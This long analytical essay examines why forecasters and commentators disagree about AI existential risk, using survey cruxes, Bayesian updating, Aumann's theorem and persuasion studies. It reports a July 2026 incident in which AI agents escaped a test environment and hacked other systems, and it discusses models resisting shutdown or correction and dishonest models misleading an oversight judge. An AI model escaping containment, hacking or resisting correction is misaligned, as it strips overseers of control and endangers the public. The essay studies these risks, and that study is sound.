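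The public expects the slowest AI progress and the fewest disasters, but it is the least hopeful about AI overall. Superforecasters expect the fastest progress and the most accidents, and they are the most hopeful. This is the opposite of what we would expect if doubt about capability were the main source of calm. People who are hopeful overall can still fear a small chance of extinction, so this doesn't reveal superforecasters' estimates of existential risk. It does show that people can come to expect very capable AI, and serious harm from it, without becoming pessimists, perhaps because they expect the benefits to be larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters associate rapid progress with a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

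Government action could also keep risk estimates down as AI improves. In wave 9, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the forecast's terms, because the models had already been released, but someone who expects governments to intervene in time could reasonably find it reassuring.

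### Five cruxes in December 2026

Unlike most forecasters, the sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 estimated in advance how particular events would change their minds. Their questions run to 2030, but the results and incidents of 2026 already bear on some of them. The median sceptic initially put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and the fourth column shows how much each event would change that estimate.

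| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' forecast | Concerned group's forecast | Would it move the median sceptic? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 20% | 10% | No | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | No | Test due in 2030 |
| AI builds and deploys better AI unasked | 2% | 10% | Slightly, to 0.21% | 2026 escape doesn't qualify |
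| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | Yes, to 1% | 2026 escape isn't enough |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 5% | 30% | Slightly, to 0.20% | Partly met |

On the mathematics question, AI would count as responsible for a solution if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces by prompting it. The eligible problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved by working with Claude, and the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's model had already solved.

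The sceptics had given this the higher probability, so they judged AI's abilities better on this question. That does not fit well with the idea that they were calm because they underestimated AI. The concerned group had expected to become slightly *less* worried. Only a new survey of the same people would show whether either side reacted as it had predicted.

In the forecasting test, an AI and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions in 2030, and the AI would have to beat the team's median forecast. Half the questions would be on subjects with long records, such as the price of oil, and half on subjects without them, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in February 2026 that the median superforecaster expects AI to overtake superforecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench, by 2028. Good Judgment's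 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report is very different from that summary. If the AI does beat the team, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's few testable predictions will have failed.

The question about AI writing AI resolves as "yes" only if an AI, without being asked, writes software that is better at writing AI software, and then deploys it without permission. If a company tells its models to speed up its research, that doesn't count, however much they help. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't count either, because they were pursuing a task, not building a successor. AI could automate most AI research under supervision, which many concerned people would find alarming, and the question would still resolve as "no".

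The question about copying and shutdown requires METR or a similar organisation to conclude that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The models must demonstrate all three abilities in the real world or a close simulation. The July escape is relevant to obtaining resources and perhaps to resisting shutdown. But it is not an evaluator's finding, and it doesn't show that the agents could have copied themselves or survived a determined attempt to stop them.

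One sceptic, James, told Rosenberg and colleagues why even a positive finding might not lead to disaster. The models might only barely have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test, and would not necessarily harm anyone or improve themselves. People would probably also strengthen their safeguards in response. This last point fits the view of some concerned participants that a good evaluation would catch the problem in time.

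The July escape comes closest to meeting the rule on power-seeking. For the rule to be met, developers must try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop after it displays one of several behaviours without being instructed to. These include taking large amounts of computing power, manipulating people into acting for it, getting around attempts to restrict it, and hacking. The agents hacked other systems, so the behaviour has occurred. Whether the rest of the rule is met depends on whether OpenAI tried to disable or destroy the model, since repairing the test environment wouldn't count.

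The sceptics had given the whole event only a 5% chance and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The July escape is such a demonstration, though a mild one. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who consider AI safe may have imagined the mildest event that would satisfy each rule, while worried people may have imagined something much worse. The sceptics' expected move from 0.1% to 0.2% may therefore be about right for an escape that people quickly contained, but too small for one they couldn't contain.

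Sceptics said the most informative event would be a change of mind among their peers. The test is whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, about 13 times the original 0.38%. The expert panel's forecasts don't show whether this is happening, because wave 9 asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity, not about extinction. Superforecasters now expect far more from AI than they did in 2022, but if they stand by the answer they gave then, even certainty about AGI would raise their estimate of extinction risk only to 1%.

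## People who changed their minds

Group medians don't show the few people who change their minds a great deal. One of them is Noah Smith, the economist who writes the blog Noahpinion. In 2023 he explained why language models didn't frighten him. He returned to the subject in December 2025, and in February 2026 he explained why he had become much more worried. Readers can compare his account of the change with what he wrote earlier.

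### Noah Smith's genie

Smith's main point in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) was that language models only talk. He listed ways humanity could die quickly, such as nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. A chatbot might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by repeating what they could find with a determined search of the literature. It might talk people into destroying themselves, but everyone would be on their guard if it had already talked someone into anything less terrible. Smith doubted that language models had brought AGI any closer and said AGI might never exist, but he conceded that it might kill us if it did.

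By late 2025 Smith had a different reason for calm. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), he admitted that he knew of no law of the universe that stops a superintelligence from killing everyone, but said he wasn't very afraid of it. As he later summarised the argument, an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. Smarter humans and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expects the same of smarter AI. This evidence is thin because humans share evolved social instincts and need one another, and neither may be true of a superintelligence. But his argument assumes that superintelligence is coming and concerns what its goals would be.

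Smith's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (February 2026) explains the change. He blames some of his gloomier tone on a bad mood, because his rabbit had been ill. He says the idea of superintelligence was not new to him, since he had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually. (This fits only loosely with his doubt in 2023 that AGI would ever exist, though by "posthuman" he also meant modified humans.) He thinks his mistake was forgetting that computer code is also a language. He hadn't foreseen that AI agents would soon write whole programs by themselves, which lets them do much more than talk.

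Smith now worries most about bioterrorism. In the full post, which Asia Times republished, he imagines a terrorist who gets around an AI's safeguards, has it design 100 deadly viruses, and then has it hack into automated laboratories to make them. He also sees a danger of starvation, because AI will soon write the software that runs tractors and food factories, and few people may still know how to repair that software if it stops working. This worries him less because many companies make AI, and people could probably use another system to fix the damage. He worries even less about robot armies, since AI will need people to do physical work for years.

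Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, then asked Smith for numbers. Shapira said in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that Smith had put the chance of extinction at 0.1% in December. Smith thought he would have put the collapse of civilisation at about 1%. He now gave roughly 10% for the two together. His estimate of the risk from superintelligence had hardly moved, although he readily accepted that AI could become godlike. The increase came from extremely capable AI that still does as it is told, which he compared to a genie. He hadn't realised how long an agent could work alone while sticking to a goal set by a human.

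Smith is an unusual convert. Most concerned people fear that AI will disobey, but he said that seeing agents go off track lowers his estimate of the risk. He argued that an unreliable agent might fail to carry out a terrorist's orders, and that its smaller failures would give society warning before a larger one. By that reasoning, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have lowered his estimate slightly.

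Before he changed his mind, Smith resembled Sceptic A, who accepts superintelligence but still expects humanity to survive. New capabilities worried Smith because they gave a human being a concrete way to kill billions of people. New capabilities shouldn't matter much to someone who already accepts superintelligence, unless they make possible a catastrophe that doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

The size of the change is less clear. Smith expects survivors and wouldn't guess whether they could rebuild, so his estimate of *existential* risk may have risen by less than a factor of ten. He also arrived at 10% partly by questioning AI models, which started at 1.5% and which he says he "badgered" until they reached 10%, and pushing in only one direction is a poor way to find the right number. Belshaw reports in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* that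 the biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer, thinks Smith's scenario is unlikely any time soon. Smith told Shapira that proof of how hard such viruses are to engineer would lower his estimate, so biologists might reassure him without his learning anything new about AI.

### New beliefs about capability

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, became alarmed in 2023. Their cases support the claim about superintelligence better than Smith's does.

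Hinton had thought that AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told Ben Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better than anything researchers could build. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he stopped believing this partly because copies of a model can run on many machines and instantly share what any one of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics needs a long and painful time to teach it to someone else. Hinton then reasoned, as defenders of instrumental convergence do, that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon see that control helps with nearly all of them. The Spectator quotes him as saying that until then he had "kind of ignored" the existential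 threat.

Bengio's case is more revealing, because he had known the argument for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood its warning about misaligned AI but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he suspected that its makers had changed little except computing power and training. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

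Russell's argument was the same in 2023 as in 2019, but Bengio now expected it to matter sooner. Few real cases come closer to the removal test, and losing his doubt about timing did lead him to worry.

The writer Sarah Constantin dropped a similar doubt, with a different result. In April 2023 she wrote a post explaining why she wasn't an AI doomer, mostly because she doubted that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew that argument and said she expected the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later. The amount of money available for AI did much to change her mind. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, but investors then gave one robotics company $675 million. She had also thought researchers were too cliquish to try unfashionable routes to AGI, but now believed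 that if the prize was large enough, less cliquish people would win it.

She did not become a doomer, and she still didn't feel worried. She still thought that AI would need experiments to master the physical world and that current models lacked real agency. But when she asked what would happen if AGI arrived, she found she had never seriously thought about it. She didn't know how likely an alien mind was to have goals incompatible with human life, or whether an AI with one rigid goal could cope with the real world. Like Sceptic B, she had rejected the argument at its first step, so neither she nor anyone else could have predicted what she would think once she accepted that step.

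Doubt about AI's capabilities can also lead someone to stop worrying. The blogger behind Deep Dish stopped being a doomer after deciding that AGI would need a very different kind of algorithm from a language model. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he accepts instrumental convergence but says it applies only to agents, which he doesn't expect language models to become. He points out that models able to complete hour-long tasks still struggled to order a burrito. He also agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, arguing that humans can in principle understand any explanation a machine can.

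His readers replied that serial killers and dictators understand explanations too, and that one who thought at the speed of a computer would be much harder to stop. He conceded that an AGI that had read every book could do an enormous amount of useful thinking before it needed to run an experiment, so speed alone would give it a big advantage over people. He then asked whether he was "back to being a doomer, just with longer timelines", though he thought some important differences remained. He is calm largely because of the limits of language models, so the progress of AI agents since then should have made him less so.

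### New beliefs about alignment and control

Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, already expected AI to become very powerful before he came to fear it. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes how he went from excitement to extreme concern. As a teenager he read about molecular manufacturing and dreamed of future technologies, and language models made that future feel close. He had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, partly because early models could discuss morality so well. Since about 2024, however, developers have relied for further progress mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Borretti thinks this makes models harder to understand and more likely to misbehave.

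He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control. He now expects them to hand control over, either because those who refuse will lose to competitors or because AI will do a better job and people will know it. He cites as evidence a professor's tweet defending the use of AI to write papers, and he suggests that many people already treat ChatGPT as an oracle. But letting a chatbot write a paper is very different from letting it run an army, and much easier to reverse. His argument about competition is stronger because it applies even to people who would rather keep control.

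Timing made Bengio worried in 2023, but by 2026 he had become less worried because he saw a way to solve alignment. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He hadn't come to expect less of AI, and said that the abilities of agents had grown exponentially. But he now believed in a technical solution he calls Scientist AI. Its developers would train it to make honest predictions about the world, with no goals of its own and no wish to please anyone. It could then check what more independent systems were doing.

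Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, exists to develop this idea, so he has reasons to believe in it besides the evidence. He also doesn't think that a solution on paper makes the world safe. He called the July escape a turning point and asked for stronger oversight and new training methods. Hinton has looked for a remedy at the same step. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2025 he urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people. In March 2026, according to the same article, he was still warning that companies had no meaningful plan for superintelligence.

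### The trouble with explaining yourself

All these people are explaining why they hold their beliefs, and they may not know the actual causes. Smith, for example, gives several explanations, including his mood, his failure to foresee AI programmers, how obedient the new agents are, and a habit of thinking only about the scenarios Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made famous.

When Shapira asked what Smith would have said a year earlier, he first answered about 10%. He then explained that he meant he would have said so if someone had told him what agents would be like. But a person who thinks capable agents would raise the risk to 10% should already allow for the chance that they will arrive. If his total was 1%, then

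P(capable agents) × 10% ≤ 1%

and he must have given capable agents at most a 10% chance. Yet he told Shapira that he had never thought agents would remain incapable, and programmers were already using them in 2025. More likely he had simply not thought about how someone might misuse them, which he also said. Carlsmith thinks that people who can see progress coming should let it worry them in advance, and that someone who goes from 0.1% to 10% had better just say "oops".

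Hinton and Bengio have also given varying accounts of why they changed their minds. At a technology conference, Hinton talked about how digital minds share knowledge, but he told The Spectator he was shocked when a Google model explained why a joke was funny. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from them which reason mattered more. Bengio's 2023 essay describes his new timeline in detail and also mentions a 20-month-old grandchild. Speaking to Goldman, he stressed the moment when the question "exploded in my face" as he wondered whether his children would have a future. He believes researchers suppress thoughts that threaten their self-image, and he admits his own thinking is probably still biased. LeCun saw the same chatbots and stayed calm, so the chatbots can't fully explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

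People who announce a change of mind aren't typical either. Shapira celebrated Smith's change of mind because he rarely sees one, and people who read the same arguments and weren't persuaded have little reason to write about it.

### Asking before and after

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by measuring beliefs before and after they read an argument. Scott Alexander tried this with more than 3,000 readers of his blog in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016). He used the last digit of each person's birth date to assign them one of five essays. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names. He had only half the participants answer the questions beforehand, to check whether doing so influenced their later answers, and it didn't seem to.

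Alexander (2016) reports in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale after people read an essay on AI. Among people who knew only a little about the subject, it rose by 0.8 points. The four essays had about the same effect, and all raised concern more than the placebo did. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. Field's reading experiment was far too small to detect a shift of this size.

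Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument.

| How likely, from 1 to 10? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligence turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

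The lowest ratings were for the arrival of human-level AI this century and for a very fast jump beyond it. This gives the claim some support, at least for readers of one blog in 2016, although a rating of 6 isn't a probability of 60%. But the essays changed views about whether a superintelligence would be hostile more than views about whether human-level AI would arrive. As Alexander suspected, people who had become more worried in general may also have raised all their answers.

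One reader objected that participants could tell which essays were meant to persuade them and might have agreed out of politeness. The effect lasted a month, which is some evidence against this, since politeness towards an essay should fade. However, about a third of participants never returned for the second survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a more dramatic result from a Harvard audience in March 2026. It is by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares presented the book's case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values. The audience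 asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. The median can change bands when a few people near the middle move.

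| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.)

These figures are weak evidence about sceptics. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book warning of human extinction from AI, and 93% already agreed that reducing that risk should be a global priority, which leaves about six people who didn't. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the average change is too high. The study had no control group, so it can't separate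 the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour. The speaker and the host wrote the study, and they didn't survey the audience again later to see whether the change lasted. By comparison, the forecasters who argued for eight weeks changed their estimates only slightly.

The downward shift among experts amounts to two people out of ten. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, but chance would explain the shift just as well. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than newcomers. This result is more informative, and it is some evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. However, newcomers moved furthest once they had heard the case, and by the end of the evening the people who had known least beforehand tended to be the most worried.

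## Why disagreement persists and what can reduce it

After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed almost as much as they had at the start. Aumann's agreement theorem seems to imply that reasonable people can't keep disagreeing like this.

### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. A prior is the probability someone would give before seeing any evidence. The estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if each person has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

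In one of Aumann's examples, two people have a coin that may be biased, and they think every degree of bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

An estimate doesn't always reveal the evidence behind it. If each person tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets one, their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own estimate. Aumann's result implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates, but one exchange may not be enough.

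He also shows that people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. His abstract example can be restated with a ball that is equally likely to be under any of four cups in a row. Nora and Omar want to know whether the ball is under an outer cup. Nora knows which half of the row it is in, and Omar knows only whether it is under cup 4. The ball is under cup 1, so Nora's estimate is 1/2, and Omar, who has ruled out cup 4, says 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Omar doesn't know that Nora can work out his, because as far as he knows the ball could be under cup 3, and then she couldn't tell whether he had ruled out cup 4.

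The disagreement ends if Omar announces his estimate and Nora then repeats hers. If the ball had been under cup 3, she would have learned that from his announcement and lowered her estimate to zero. Because she didn't, Omar can infer that the ball is in the left half, and he changes his estimate to 1/2.

Neither of Aumann's assumptions holds in the dispute about AI. Sharing estimates makes them common knowledge only if people trust each other. The forecasters shared their numbers, but each group cared little whether the other group's favourite experts changed their minds. And you can't tell from a forecast of 20% how much evidence it is based on, just as you can't from an estimate of 2/3 for the coin.

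The priors probably differ too. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what humans did to less intelligent species. Both groups knew both facts, so exchanging information couldn't settle which was the better guide. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against that view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?", which Econlib summarises, uses the theorem to challenge people who knowingly disagree, but acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions are strong.

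### When equals disagree

Philosophers discuss a similar problem called peer disagreement, in which the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally good at such sums in the past, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. According to the equal weight view, each should now think the two answers about equally likely, and neither may dismiss the other's answer merely because it differs from their own.

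A good argument for this is that if you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed with a peer, then after enough disagreements you would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

The opposing, steadfast view is that peers who disagree may sometimes keep their opinions. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident of something and the other slightly less confident. If the evidence makes both levels of confidence reasonable, he sees no reason for either person to change theirs. A defender of the equal weight view can answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly finds this hard to believe when confidence comes in fine degrees. His example involves a small difference, though, and it is much less obvious that the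 same evidence could make both 0.1% and 20% reasonable.

Kelly also points out that peers can agree on the wrong answer. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, the evidence supports a confidence of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they will agree on 80%, which is further from 30% than the first person's original answer.

Even people who want to compromise have to decide where the middle is. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.1% and a concerned person's is 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, which is half the concerned person's estimate but a hundred times the sceptic's. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, roughly 16 times the sceptic's estimate and a thirteenth of the concerned person's.

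Deciding who counts as a peer is even harder. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five signs non-experts can use to identify experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are disputed for AI risk. Superforecasters have good records on short-range questions, but the experts in the 2022 tournament did better on the AI questions. AI safety researchers know the subject best, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

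The sceptic may also think the concerned person is wrong about how fast AI will progress, what it will want and how far to trust long arguments. These would be good reasons to doubt someone's judgement about AI risk if they weren't part of the same dispute. If both people set them aside, they have little left to judge each other by. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that when people can't tell who is better placed to judge, they should probably respond as they would to a peer. On the equal weight view, both groups of forecasters therefore moved too little, unless they had independent reasons to trust their own side more.

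### How the same evidence moves two people

Two people's estimates of the risk can move further apart even if they accept the same new evidence and agree on its strength. Both multiply their odds by the same factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger isn't.

A finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not multiplies the odds of danger by ten. A sceptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. A concerned person at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. The table continues with two more findings of the same strength.

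| Findings so far | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| One | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| Two | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| Three | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |

Both people have updated correctly at every step, though an observer might conclude that the sceptic had ignored the evidence, because the gap in percentage points more than triples after one finding. The concerned person's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's at both the start and the end, so the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, never changes. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in percentage points. A finding ten times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is would take the concerned person from 20% to 2.4% and the sceptic from 0.1% to 0.01%.

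Three findings bring the sceptic to 50% only if they are independent, meaning that even for someone who knows about the others, each is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Three reports of the same escape would count as roughly one finding. If the second finding were only twice as likely, rather than ten times, once the first was known, the sceptic would be at 2% after both instead of 9%.

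### How much a sceptic can expect to move

A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average is higher than their current estimate, they already have a reason to raise the estimate.

This limits how alarmed a sceptic can expect to become. Let *q* be the chance that someone at 0.1% gives to ever reaching 1%. If that happens, their estimate will be at least 1% when they get there. If it never happens, their estimate can't end up below zero. So

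0.1% ≥ *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 0%

and *q* is at most 10%. Even that would require complete reassurance in every other case. If the other cases lead to 0.05% on average, *q* is about 5%. By the same reasoning, the sceptic can't give more than a 0.2% chance to ever reaching 50%.

The sceptical forecaster who multiplied their forecast by ten, because they expected any change to be upwards, came close to applying this rule. The rule also explains why the events that would most alarm the sceptics in that exercise had so little value of information for them, since they thought those events very unlikely.

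Concerned people have more room to lower their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can consistently assign a probability as high as 82% to one day lowering that estimate to 2%, since they already think survival is the more likely outcome.

The limit applies to sceptics' own expectations, so a concerned person can consistently give a sceptic a higher chance of becoming alarmed than the sceptic would. Suppose both think a finding has a 50% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The sceptic will put the overall chance of the finding at about 5%, and the concerned person will put it at 14%.

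### One event, two meanings

So far the two people have agreed on what the evidence indicates, but people often disagree about that too. Many people concerned about AI risk saw the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a sign that developers can't contain what they build. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. By Smith's reasoning, an agent that strays from its task is less useful to terrorists and gives society a warning.

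For illustration, suppose the concerned person thinks such an escape is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The sceptic thinks it is half as likely, because a world where failures come early and do little harm is a safer one. The concerned person goes from 20% to 43%, and the sceptic goes from 0.1% to 0.05%. The ratio between their odds rises from 250 to 1,500, so this time the gap in log-odds grows as well. Their disagreement about the escape depends on whether people learn from accidents, as Carlsmith expects and Yampolskiy doubts, so it would be more useful to argue about that than about the escape.

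Agreeing beforehand on what an event would mean makes the result harder to reinterpret. Two people who commit to the 50% and 5% figures must both multiply their odds by ten if the finding appears. If it hasn't appeared by the deadline, they must multiply their odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the concerned person's probability from 20% to 11.6%. This keeps the concerned person from later saying that the AI was just hiding its abilities, and the sceptic from saying that an early failure is good news.

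*unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* recommends agreeing on precursors for a different reason, which is that nobody has defined "doom" precisely. Even a demon that knew the position of every atom in some future year would still have to decide whether that arrangement counted as doom. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* defends assigning probabilities to unique events but also says much of the value of such forecasts lies in identifying precursors. The two sides can therefore work on the same list of precursors even if they disagree about whether a probability of doom means anything.

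### Evidence that suits the doubt

The guests on Fridman's podcast disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, which evidence can at least partly address. But a finding helps only if it bears on the step in the argument that a person doubts. Sceptic A, who expects superintelligence but not the danger, and Sceptic B, who doubts superintelligence, both initially put the risk at about 0.1%. The table shows how their estimates change after each sees one finding that is ten times as likely when the step it concerns is true as when it is false.

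| | Before | After a finding that superintelligence will arrive | After a finding that its goals will conflict with ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic A | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.47% |
| Sceptic B | 0.10% | 0.97% | 0.16% |

The first finding raises B's estimate almost tenfold and hardly affects A's. The second raises A's estimate about fivefold and B's by a little over half. Someone who shows A one impressive model after another will probably conclude that A is stubborn, when A already expected such models.

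Capability tests could persuade people who doubt how far AI can go, but only if the tests address the limits those people have in mind. For Pinker, that means tests in fields where experiments are slow, such as biology, not another mathematical proof. For people who doubt an intelligence explosion, the most useful measurement is whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. If it doesn't, that should reassure people who expect an explosion.

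To address doubts about danger, researchers need experiments on what AI systems do when their goals and their instructions diverge. They could give models several ordinary goals and a chance to avoid correction, then repeat the test with more capable models. The trend matters more than any single failure, because both sides expect failures. Concerned people should worry less if more capable models resist correction less often, even with no sign that they are being tested, and Sceptic A should worry more if they resist more often.

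Oversight experiments test whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger systems. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI models on expert-level exam questions. Two models that disagreed about an answer discussed it, and another model judged the result. The judge was right 62.1% of the time when the two models worked together to resolve their disagreement, compared with 49.2% when each had to defend its original answer.

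That is a clear improvement, but a supervisor who is wrong more than a third of the time isn't much of a safeguard. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are generally honest, and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest one. Many concerned people worry about dishonest models, so a similar test with models that try to mislead the judge would be more relevant to them.

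A shared definition can address conceptual doubts. Someone who considers "superintelligence" meaningless can still estimate how likely it is that one company's systems will outperform the best human teams at hacking, persuasion and weapons design by 2040. Catastrophe also needs a careful definition, since a less strict one cut the gap between the two groups of forecasters from a factor of well over 100 to 32. But shared definitions remove only the disagreement that comes from wording, and a factor of 32 is still large.

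Some sceptics distrust any long chain of reasoning about the future. Another long argument won't persuade them, but a track record might. Forecasters could collect old arguments of this kind, check the steps whose predicted dates have passed, and compare their accuracy with that of simple extrapolation. AI 2027 has started to do this for its own scenario. But successes over two or three years are weak evidence about 2100, and people tend to remember the long arguments that proved right.

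### Looking for a double crux

Before choosing a remedy, people need to know what they disagree about. Double crux is a method for finding this out, developed at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In *Double Crux*, Sabien describes two people who disagree about a claim A, such as that schools should require uniforms. They look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about and that would change both their minds about A. For example, B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. If the supporter would give up on uniforms if B were false, and the opponent would accept them if B were true, they can investigate B instead of arguing about uniforms.

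The two people first state their disagreement in specific terms, with numbers if possible. Each lists their own cruxes separately, to avoid copying the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find a possible shared crux, each imagines it turning out either way and checks whether their opinion would really change. If that crux is too vague to test, they look for an underlying claim. The method requires both people to accept that they might be wrong and that the other has real reasons for disagreeing.

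Double crux suits some disputes about AI risk better than others. If a concerned person's argument is a chain of steps, each step is close to a crux, because the argument fails if any step does. Sceptic B mainly doubts that superintelligence will arrive, so that question is a double crux for B and the concerned person. Sceptic C doubts several steps. Conceding that superintelligence will arrive would raise C's estimate only to 2.7%, so no single claim would change C's mind. Sabien says that people whose view rests on many partial cruxes should say so and carry on.

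There is little evidence on how well double crux works. A chapter in the CFAR handbook, also called *Double Crux*, reports some preliminary success but says that the method "has yet to receive formal study". The exam-question experiment provides some indirect evidence, since Jiang and colleagues based their cooperative method partly on double crux. In each round, the two models looked for the crux, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. But these were AI models, and their questions had known answers, which questions about existential risk do not. The experiment also used only cases where at least one of the two models began with the right answer.

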